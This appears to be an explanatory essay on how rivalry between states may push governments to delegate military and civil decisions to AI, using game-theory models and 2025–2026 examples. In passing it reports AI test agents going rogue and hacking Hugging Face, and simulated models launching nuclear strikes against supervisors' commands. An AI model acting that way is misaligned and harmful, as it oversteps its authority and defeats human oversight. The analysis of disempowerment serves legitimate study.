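# Competition between states and the loss of human control over government: how the race works and whether one state can leave it

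## Background: human control of government and rivalry between states

Governments have begun to let AI systems make decisions that officials used to make. When two states compete for power, each may gain by handing more decisions to AI than its rival does, and this could continue until people no longer control their armies, ministries, courts and legislatures. Researchers disagree about how strong this pressure is and whether a single state can leave the competition without losing to those that stay.

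Suppose two neighbouring states distrust each other, and both use AI systems to work out where to move air-defence batteries and how to shift money between weapons programmes. In the northern state, the system drafts an order and an official reads and signs it, which takes an hour for the batteries and three weeks for the money. The southern government stops requiring a signature, so its batteries now move within seconds of a radar contact and its money moves overnight. No southern official has lost their post, and the defence minister could in principle restore the requirement tomorrow, but that would slow the state down while it faces an enemy. In the north, the general staff has started to question whether an official's review is worth an hour's delay.

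Some governments also plan to hand civilian work to AI. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. The plan is a target, and it does not specify which decisions would be issued without an official's approval. The government's stated reasons are lower costs, higher productivity and quicker services. Apart from some pride in being first in the world, it does not mention rivalry with other states. Governments may therefore delegate to AI even without a race, and a race would give them a further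 reason to do so.

### Control and delegation

Human control over governance means people's ability to make, check, contest and reverse the decisions of the state that rules them. People can keep part of this ability and lose the rest. For example, voters who can remove a government every four years may still have no way to contest a tax assessment that no official understands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently sideline humanity, similarly defines human influence as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The ability has to be practical because a right of appeal does little good if the decision takes effect long before anyone hears the appeal.

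*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person, cabinet or electorate must be able to set goals and change them later. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and its parts must pursue compatible goals. Control therefore always belongs to a particular person or group, at a particular level. A president who replaces a stubborn civil service with obedient AI systems may gain control while the citizens lose it. Under the definition given earlier, which concerns the people whom the state rules, that is a loss of control.

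Delegation means giving a decision to an AI system so that no person makes it or can check it in time. The everyday word is wider. Ministers delegate to civil servants all the time, but they keep the means to alter the rules, the objectives and the civil servant's authority. Much therefore depends on what exactly a government hands over, and the main possibilities are these:

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | What a person still does | Nearest military term |
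|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a decision | Decides, and may refuse | Human in the loop |
| Supervised action | Acts by itself | Watches, and can halt it | Human on the loop |
| Unsupervised decision | Decides and acts | Sets goals and limits beforehand, reviews afterwards | Human out of the loop |

The terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop" come from debates about weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. An "in the loop" weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This includes a guided missile that finds its own way to a chosen target. An "out of the loop" weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

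A single machine can belong in more than one row of the table. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American firm Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril markets the drone as supervised by an operator, and the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each strike. A state that owned such drones could delegate the decision to strike by changing its rules of use, without adding any hardware that a rival could photograph.

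The labels can also overstate human control. Writers in War on the Rocks have suggested dropping the talk of loops because it implies a continuous human oversight that does not exist. Supervised action becomes delegation as soon as events move too fast for the supervisor. Advice can also turn into delegation. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI in government to the secretariat of an old empire, which ruled by choosing what the emperor read and drafting what he signed. Its main modern example is an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients. The system's output counted as correct until the recipient proved otherwise, which poor people could not do in practice, and ministers heard little of the damage until its scale forced a Royal Commission. The same thing could happen without advanced AI. The inquiry suggests that human control over this decision was badly weakened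 but not lost.

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a move in civilian ministries from tools that support decisions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. Officials disagree about how far this should go. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages an IT programme at the US Department of Agriculture, thinks cuts mean his department can no longer keep a person in the loop. He wants AI systems to "do the work, and then report back to us", though with minimal privileges and on closely monitored networks. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people in the loop. A person who receives a report only after the system has acted can review the decision and perhaps reverse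 it, but cannot prevent it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. Discussions of AI risk have often focused on a sudden takeover, in which a powerful system escapes its makers and seizes power, but this slower process doesn't require any AI system to plan it or want power. Each replacement may be sensible by itself. Yet as institutions depend less on human work and judgment, they have less reason to answer to human wishes. Competition makes it hard to prevent this by holding back, because a firm, official or state that does so to keep people in charge loses ground to rivals that eventually displace it.

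*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces. Commanders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines will keep choosing the machines. As they do, operations will grow more opaque, until oversight is unworkable even for an officer who wants to exercise it.

This argument rests on incentives, and nobody has yet observed a state losing human control of its government entirely. The conclusion depends on two premises that are open to doubt, namely that the small steps are hard to reverse and that rivals punish states that refuse to take them. If either premise is false, people could notice the loss and repair it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly counts disempowerment as permanent only where people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The narrower point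 that people can lose control without machines gaining it seems secure. Chin and colleagues, who build on the work of Kulveit and his co-authors, also argue for it from their own definition of control, on which AI can disrupt people's ability to pursue their goals without acquiring control of anything itself.

The idea that competition can select against things people value is older than the present debate. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a future in which people have copied their minds onto computers and outsource more and more of their thinking, from arithmetic to personal decisions, to specialised modules. Those who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and the others outcompete them. Bostrom worried that conscious beings might vanish from such a world, which is a different loss from losing political control. He presented this only as a possibility,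 and saw no strong reason to think that competition would or would not run this way.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) argues that if intense competition makes decision-makers sacrifice safety for performance, it will also make them sacrifice any other human value that stands in the way of performance. Dafoe called this value erosion, citing Bostrom, and gave privacy and relative equality as examples of values that global economic competition is already eroding. Human control over governance would be another such value. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gave a starker account, in which once one group adopts an advantageous technology, the others must either adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

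### Two races

Dafoe's generalisation combines two kinds of competition that are easily confused. In a development race, rival states hurry to build more capable AI and sacrifice some safety, which makes it more likely that an AI system malfunctions or escapes its makers. In a delegation race, states hand more government decisions to AI so as not to fall behind, and people lose control even if every system works exactly as its designers intended.

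Development races and delegation races may also end differently. Many writers expect a development race to have something like a finishing line, because superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost all cognitive work, might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all rivals). A delegation race has no such line, because there is always another office to automate. The state that is behind (the laggard) can also catch up with the leader by ordering its offices to use the same systems, if it can buy or copy them.

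The development race and the delegation race intensify each other. Better AI raises the gain from delegation, because a state loses more by waiting for an official's signature when its AI systems are faster and more often right. Delegation can also speed development, for instance if a government lets AI systems approve power stations, research grants and purchases of computer chips. Yet a state could leave one race and stay in the other. It might build the best AI in the world and still require a person's signature on every order, or it might build none and run its ministries on imported systems. The distinction matters for judging evidence, because most formal models describe the development race, while writers have mostly argued about the delegation race in prose.

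### Games between states

The terms used here to describe both races come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the result may not be good for any of them.

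In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If they play only once, the sole equilibrium is for both to defect. A stag hunt (or trust dilemma) is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In this game, restraint is each player's best choice if and only if it expects the other to show restraint too. The two equilibria are for everyone to hunt the stag or for everyone to chase rabbits.

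Two states deciding whether to delegate may be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on what each would prefer if it were certain that its rival would keep officials in charge. In a stag hunt, each would then prefer to keep its own officials in charge too, so the problem is mistrust. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather delegate and exploit the extra speed, so trust alone will not help.

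Governments do reason in these terms, sometimes badly. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, reasoned that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it built and Russia did not. If both built, the advantages would cancel and the money would be spent, but that was still much better than letting Russia build alone. He concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that this strongly biased the analysis. The omission also makes it impossible to tell which game the two empires were in.

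American policy on autonomous weapons leaves a similar gap. The United States does not ban them, and according to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence officials have said that it may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. That is a best response to a rival's defection in either game. Distinguishing the two games would require knowing what the United States would do if its competitors held back.

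Jervis also explains why states find it harder to cooperate than Rousseau's hunters do. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may not be in ten years. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy able to do that could also threaten every other country with a coast or colonies. Even if the southern state in the opening example dropped the signature purely for defence, its neighbour still has to live beside an army that reacts in seconds.

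*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each nation should insist that its adversaries keep human control over their forces, and presents this as counterintuitive. Game theory would lead us to expect it, however, because in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma each player wants the other to hold back. The difficulty is what each nation must offer in return.

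Players in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate. Jervis notes that if they expect to meet again indefinitely, defection is no longer the only rational choice, and that cooperation then becomes more likely as they gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from exploiting each other, and lose less from being exploited.

### Three meanings of exit

Writers who disagree about "unilateral exit" from a race often mean different things by it. Stopping alone means that one state ceases to race while its rivals continue. Few would deny that a government can do this by passing a law. Holding out, which is harder, means that the state then survives with people still in charge. Halting the race means that one state's action causes the others to stop as well. Showing that a small, well-defended country could keep its human officials for decades supports the claim that a state can hold out, but not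 that it can halt the race. Likewise, objecting that stopping alone is futile because rivals will carry on does not settle whether the state that stopped would come to harm.

Jervis's discussion of exploitation bears mainly on holding out. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, instead of defecting out of fear. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could watch disturbances on the Continent and act once an aggressor had shown its intentions, whereas Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would by then have been in grave danger. The general condition for waiting is defensive advantage, which means that protecting oneself is much easier than conquering or coercing others. The comparison may not carry over to delegation, because Britain could count on advance warning, whereas a rival that delegates by changing its rules of use may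 give very little.

Halting the race depends more on what the rivals want. In a stag hunt, visible and credible restraint may be enough, because the rivals' best response is then to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, they will carry on unless someone changes their incentives or takes away their ability to race. Bostrom thought that if competition began to work against what people value, the only lasting remedy would be a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top. A treaty could in principle produce one, and so could conquest by a state with a decisive strategic advantage, but neither would guarantee that humans made its decisions.

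## What a state gains by letting AI make decisions

How much a state would gain by delegating partly determines what it wants its rivals to do, and that gain is easy to overstate. A ministry that gives its analysts' work to AI may become far more effective while an official still makes every decision. The gain from delegation is only what the ministry adds by then removing the official. In the example of the two neighbours, the northern state already has most of the benefits of AI. The southern state's additional gain is an hour saved on its batteries and three weeks on its money. Only this additional gain drives people out of government, and it is the payoff from delegating when two states play against each other.

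Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI because they compete with one another, because it makes administration quicker and cheaper, and because rulers can control it more firmly than they can control human officials. They also argue, about firms rather than states, that AI is easier to scale up than a human workforce. Some of these advantages depend more than others on removing people from the decision.

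### Speed, scale, cost and obedience

A state can gain much of the speed AI offers while people still make the decisions. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, credits AI with making sensing up to a thousand times faster. Asked whether AI would equip service members or replace them, he answered "It has to be both", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces across land, sea, air and other domains has three stages, called sense, make sense and act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* places AI chiefly in the middle stage, where it sorts incoming information so that a commander can decide sooner.

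However, using AI in this way makes the commander look slow. Suppose the northern general staff used to take nine hours to prepare an order for its batteries, and an official then took an hour to check it. The check made up a tenth of the delay. If AI prepares the order in one minute, the same check makes up 60 of the 61 minutes, and anyone who wants the army to move faster will focus on the official's check.

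Competition between states rewards removing people from decisions mainly where an opponent can act before a person has finished checking. This applies much more to air defence than to a pensions office. If a human check takes an hour, a missile can arrive before it is finished. A pension claimant would also like a quicker answer, but no foreign power gains from the delay.

AI may also let a state coordinate larger forces, though the case for this is more mixed. A commander cannot give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies are divided into companies, platoons and squads. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that machines might not need such a hierarchy. He imagined a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. People would have to organise themselves differently to play it, while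 networked robots could coordinate all their movements at once. He expects swarms of drones to attack from several directions together and repair their own communications. In Ukraine, however, he said people still steered most of the tens of thousands of drones remotely, and the drones hardly cooperated.

Large numbers alone do not force a state to delegate. If 10,000 drones each proposed one target an hour, and an officer needed thirty seconds to approve or refuse each target, 84 officers could deal with all of them, and a large army could supply that many. Close coordination is harder to combine with human approval, because the officers could not judge how 10,000 attacks fit together while the plan keeps changing.

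Cost gives a state much the same reason as speed to drop human review. AI saves most of the labour even when an official still reviews its drafts, but the official's salary is then the most visible expense left. The IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture who thought that cuts had made human review untenable was in roughly this position, and the pressure didn't depend on a threat from a rival state. Removing the reviewer may also fail to save money, because somebody must later pay for the errors the reviewer would have caught, as with the automated welfare debts that led to a Royal Commission.

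AI makes a government more obedient only if it replaces officials. Officials can refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and those who receive advice from AI can still refuse. Replacing them benefits the ruler but may harm the state, since officials sometimes refuse orders that would have been disastrous. It also weakens citizens, because the ruler no longer needs their cooperation. A ruler may want to replace officials even without a foreign enemy, although an enemy makes it easier to justify.

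AI systems also might not obey. In July 2026 hundreds of test agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites simulations by Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 language models and found cases of models launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer. The launches were only simulated, and the models tested are now well behind the best, but a ruler who dismissed a difficult general staff on the assumption that AI would obey would be taking a considerable risk.

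### The military case

The argument that competition removes people from decisions is strongest in war, especially in missile defence. Since at least the 1980s, states have had air and missile defences that can fire by themselves, because incoming missiles leave people too little time to respond. The crew of an American warship can switch on an automated mode in which the system detects threats and shoots them down. Requiring a sailor to approve each shot would lose the time that automation saves, so nearly all the gain here comes from removing the person.

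Navies and armies have rarely used these modes in combat, and there have been accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Scharre mentions these incidents as part of militaries' limited experience with this kind of machine control.

In missile defence, machines have only narrow authority. People choose when to switch the system on and where to send the ship, and the targets are mostly objects flying towards it. The range of decisions machines make would have to grow a great deal before it affected human control over government. Scharre thinks it may grow that much over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along a whole front. People would then be like a coach on the sideline, who can change the instructions but cannot step in during play. Some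 Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which war becomes too fast for people to control.

Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" and the machines' decisions were bad but faster. The worry is that a state could be certain its officers decide better than any machine and still feel compelled to remove them. Such a race would be purely about delegation, since it does not require anyone to build better AI.

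Copying the rival is only one possible answer to Work's question. A state could also disperse and protect its forces so that a fast, badly judged attack would achieve little. Work also assumes that the state knows what its rival has done. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government that cannot tell how much its rival has delegated to AI may race to match a machine army the rival does not have.

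Scharre describes armed forces as conservative. Cavalry officers did not welcome the tank, and nobody can be sure which methods work until there is a war. He also thinks that having a technology first matters less than finding the best way to use it. If he is right, the pressure to delegate decisions to AI may be fairly weak in peacetime and then rise abruptly after a war in which automated forces do well.

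Such a race has already removed people from trading decisions in financial markets. Trading firms automated because slower firms lost money to faster ones, and their algorithms now act within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to intervene. This has led to flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. Scharre asks whether two automated armies could escalate in the same way and produce a "flash war". Exchanges have limited the damage from crashes with circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too violently, but no equivalent institution can suspend a war. The analogy supports the claim that competition can remove people from decisions even when the outcome is bad for everyone. It is weaker as a forecast of war, because a trading firm makes thousands of small bets a day and can learn from them, while a general staff seldom fights and may be destroyed if it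 is wrong.

States have also considered automating nuclear weapons, mainly to ensure that they can retaliate rather than to react faster than the enemy. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed the "dead hand", meant to make retaliation possible even if an American first strike killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much the final launch depended on officers in a bunker. Rendall and colleagues treat the system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state delegates because it fears that its leaders will be killed before they can order retaliation. This kind of automation could even give living leaders more time, since they would not have to launch at the first warning to be sure of retaliating.

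Rendall and colleagues write mostly about the development race, but they connect it to the delegation race. They argue that a race to build AI would speed up the automation of warfare and so leave people less time to decide in a crisis. They also doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control of nuclear launches, although several states have given assurances that they will.

### What human judgement is worth

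Removing people from decisions has drawbacks for the state itself, which limits how far it would go out of self-interest alone. Scharre reports a strong belief among senior American officers that people should stay in the loop, although official policy does not require it. Their reasons are partly practical, since a system that works well in tests may fail against an enemy who behaves unexpectedly, and two opposing systems may interact in ways neither side has tested. Scharre expects strong pressure to remove people "at least in certain kinds of scenarios", but he thinks human control has military value elsewhere, above all in controlling escalation.

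Scharre's main argument is about ambiguous orders. A government can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. The officer may be unsure what that means in practice, but can be trusted to work it out from the situation. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, and thinks that more autonomy would have made the Cuban missile crisis more brittle. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne for a similar point, that an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made errors in that crisis that officials on both sides avoided.

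The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on watch outside Moscow in September 1983. His screen showed one American missile, then four more. Petrov distrusted the satellite warning system because it was new, and he thought a country starting a nuclear war would send far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

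His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that this may be true of hard-coded software but not of current language models, which know a lot about nuclear strategy and can be trained to be cautious. The objection is fair, since a modern model could be told that the satellites were new and could work out that five missiles made no sense. Whether it would do so reliably has to be tested, and the published tests are not reassuring. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models act as national leaders able to negotiate trade deals, mount cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated. Violent actions were rarer than peaceful ones, but some of the escalations were sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. The experiment tested only models,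 so we can't tell from it whether people in the same position would have done better. The models are also several generations old.

More direct comparisons exist for everyday decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

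This finding weakens the hope that accuracy will keep officials in their posts. It implies that as AI improves, a supervisor who can overrule it will make decisions worse as well as slower. But the experiments used older systems and tasks far simpler than governing. They also measured average accuracy, whereas Petrov mattered because of his judgment on a single night. And even where an official doesn't improve accuracy, a state may want one to sign off on decisions so that citizens have somebody to question and hold responsible. The pressure to remove people therefore varies with the decision. It is already overwhelming when a missile is seconds away, likely to grow for routine decisions that AI makes better, and weakest for the choice to go to war.

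### What governments had handed over by late 2026

The largest military project is the American Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service is to set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for proposing a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. A new command of this type needs a statute. If Congress does not pass one in time, the memo's signatories wrote, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority (to people, not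 to AI).

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver combat power "while winning the cost exchange", which means using cheap drones to destroy expensive weapons. A state can have this advantage while a person approves every strike, and the mission does not settle who decides to fire. So far the Pentagon has announced an organisation and a timetable for buying and using many more drones. This does not transfer any decision to a machine, but the Pentagon will soon own far more machines to which it could transfer decisions by changing a rule.

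Rivalry is plainly the motive. The team setting up the command is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. France won the war in the end, as Vincent remarks, so an early advantage in weapons may not last. Companies can also resist a state's plans for AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* mentions that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resisted the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

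Civilian governments have made bolder announcements, for different reasons. The United Arab Emirates cites cost and quality of service as reasons for its agentic AI plan. In April 2025, a year before announcing the plan, the Emirati cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which uses AI to propose and draft changes to laws. Officials expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. People still enact the laws, so the AI's role is advisory, but its advice could become hard to refuse if drafts arrive faster than anyone can read them.

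Albania went furthest in how it described an AI system's role. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system that already helped citizens use government services online, as a minister who would take charge of public procurement and rid it of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so legal authority remained with a person. The motive was distrust of the state's own officials, which makes Albania an example of how obedient AI can appeal to a government. No foreign rival was involved, and cost was apparently secondary.

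No government in these new projects has clearly given AI final authority over decisions that rivals compete on. The clearest transfer of authority is still the warship's automated mode, which is about forty years old. The lack of clearer recent cases is weak evidence against the delegation race, because changes in rules of use are easy to hide and civilian offices may delegate without an announcement by letting reviews lapse. But most of the race remains a prediction, and cost and distrust of officials have so far moved civilian governments towards AI at least as much as foreign rivalry has.

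### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should give decision-making power to AI at all. Most of them were thinking about the development race and what would follow if someone built superintelligence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry, in an October lecture at Harvard, that AI would come to run companies and governing bodies. He said people accepted this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they thought it good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed developer at a large AI company who had reached this view with regret. He told her that once superintelligence exists, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go."

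Ball detests this view and argues against it partly on empirical grounds. He thinks people who held it five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted much more unemployment and much less human influence than we see. In his opinion, they underestimated how well people keep their roles. According to The Harvard Crimson, he conceded that he could be wrong, and that much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones. His evidence comes mainly from the labour market. A state may fear that keeping its officials puts more at risk than the profits a firm risks by keeping its staff.

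On 25 November, AI leaders quarrelled over whether to let AI make decisions for people. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. Once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

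Rival executives disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving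 a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view was mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed about the slogans. Axios stood by its original report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

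The named executives agree, at least in public, on who should govern. They disagree about tasks, and Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is hard to apply to a state. Assessing a tax bill, moving an air-defence battery and drafting a regulation are all tasks. A government could automate each of them for good reasons and never decide to hand over governance, while its citizens lost the ability to check or contest most of what it did. Altman described something similar in July 2025, when he spoke of a society that relies on AI it cannot understand and drifts in a strange direction "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

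In another remark that Mills collected, Amodei told CBS in February 2026 that if hostile states were the first to field weapons that need no human operator, democracies might one day need such weapons to defend themselves. Someone who opposes government by AI on principle may therefore still accept machines that decide whom to kill if a rival fields them first. Like the American officials who say that competitors may compel them to build such weapons, Amodei was describing a response to a rival that has already delegated these decisions. His remark leaves open what he would want if the rival held back.

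## The choice to hand over decisions as a game between two states

Whether a state would hand over decisions if its rivals held back depends on how much it values an advantage over them and how much it minds losing control of its own government. A small game describing the delegation race helps separate these considerations. The game is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary because nobody has measured the quantities in it.

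Two rival states each decide whether to keep people in charge of government decisions or to delegate those decisions to AI. They choose once, and neither knows what the other will do. Three quantities matter:

- g is what a state gains by being the only one that delegates.
- l is what a state loses by being the only one that does not.
- k is what it costs a state to lose human control over its own government.

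If both states keep people in charge, each gets 0. If one delegates alone, it gets g − k and the other gets −l. If both delegate, neither has an edge, and each gets −k. In the example of the two neighbours, g is what the south gains militarily by moving its batteries an hour sooner, l is the danger this creates for the north, and k is what southerners lose when no official can check the orders.

### How the cost of losing control changes the game

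If its rival keeps people in charge, a state gets g − k by delegating and 0 by keeping people in charge too, so it would delegate first if g is larger than k. If the rival delegates, the state gets −k by delegating and −l by keeping people in charge, so it would follow if l is larger than k.

Suppose that g = 3 and l = 4. One state's payoffs for three values of k are:

| Outcome | k = 2 | k = 3.5 | k = 5 |
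|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state delegates | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only the rival delegates | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Both delegate | −2 | −3.5 | −5 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is always best |

With k = 2, a state does better by delegating whatever its rival does, so both delegate and get −2, though each would get 0 if neither delegated. With k = 3.5, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to keep its officials, it keeps its own, because delegating alone would give it −0.5 instead of 0. If it expects the rival to delegate, it delegates too, because that gives it −3.5 instead of −4. With k = 5, a state does better by keeping people in charge whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this last game Harmony, but a state with these payoffs may still be badly hurt if its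 rival's payoffs are different.

A fourth game is possible if g is larger than l. With g = 4, l = 3 and k = 3.5, each state wants to delegate only if the other holds back. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to commit first so that the other gives way. This game seems less likely between military rivals, who usually have more to lose from being overpowered than to gain from overpowering someone else.

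### When stopping alone pays

Suppose both states have delegated, and one considers bringing its officials back. It now gets −k and would get −l if it stopped alone, so it is better off stopping alone only if k exceeds l. The gain g does not affect this choice, because neither state has an advantage once both have delegated. A state may therefore delegate to gain g and then be unable to leave because l is large.

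In the stag hunt with k = 3.5, stopping alone would lower a state's payoff from −3.5 to −4, so it carries on, even though it would never have started if it had trusted its rival. With k = 5, stopping alone is the better choice because it raises the payoff from −5 to −4, but this is still much worse than the 0 the state would get if both stopped.

The condition that k exceed l is also harder to meet than it looks from the numbers. If a rival that delegates could conquer the state or dictate its laws, the state's people would lose control of their government anyway. The loss l would then include roughly all of k, plus the other harms of defeat, so k could not exceed it. A state can therefore gain by stopping alone only if it could fall behind and still hold out with people in charge. Defensive advantage helps because it reduces l. If a state with k = 3.5 disperses and protects its forces until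 l falls from 4 to 2.5, it no longer needs to delegate when its rival does.

A rival's delegation may also do a state some harm h that does not depend on the state's own choice. For instance, the rival's automated army might mistake an exercise for an attack and open fire, and this might be just as likely whether people or machines command the state's own forces. If the rival has delegated, the state gets −l − h by keeping people in charge and −k − h by delegating. Since h cancels out, the state still only has to compare l with k. Even an enormous h gives it no reason to stop alone, though it does give it a strong reason to want the rival to stop and to offer a lot in return.

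The harm cancels out of a state's decision only if it is the same whether or not the state delegates. If two automated armies are more likely to go to war by accident than one automated army facing human officers, a state adds to the danger by delegating, and that added danger is a reason to stop.

A similar cancellation occurs in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which models two countries that can each develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate and neglect the risks. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from catastrophes such as uncontrolled AI or war between great powers. A country facing a cautious rival would bring c on itself by accelerating, so it holds back if c is larger than the expected gain from a better chance of being first. But if the rival is already accelerating, the country will suffer c whatever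 it does, so it does better to accelerate too. A large enough c can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game where mutual caution is stable, but no value of c makes it worthwhile for one country to hold back while the other accelerates.

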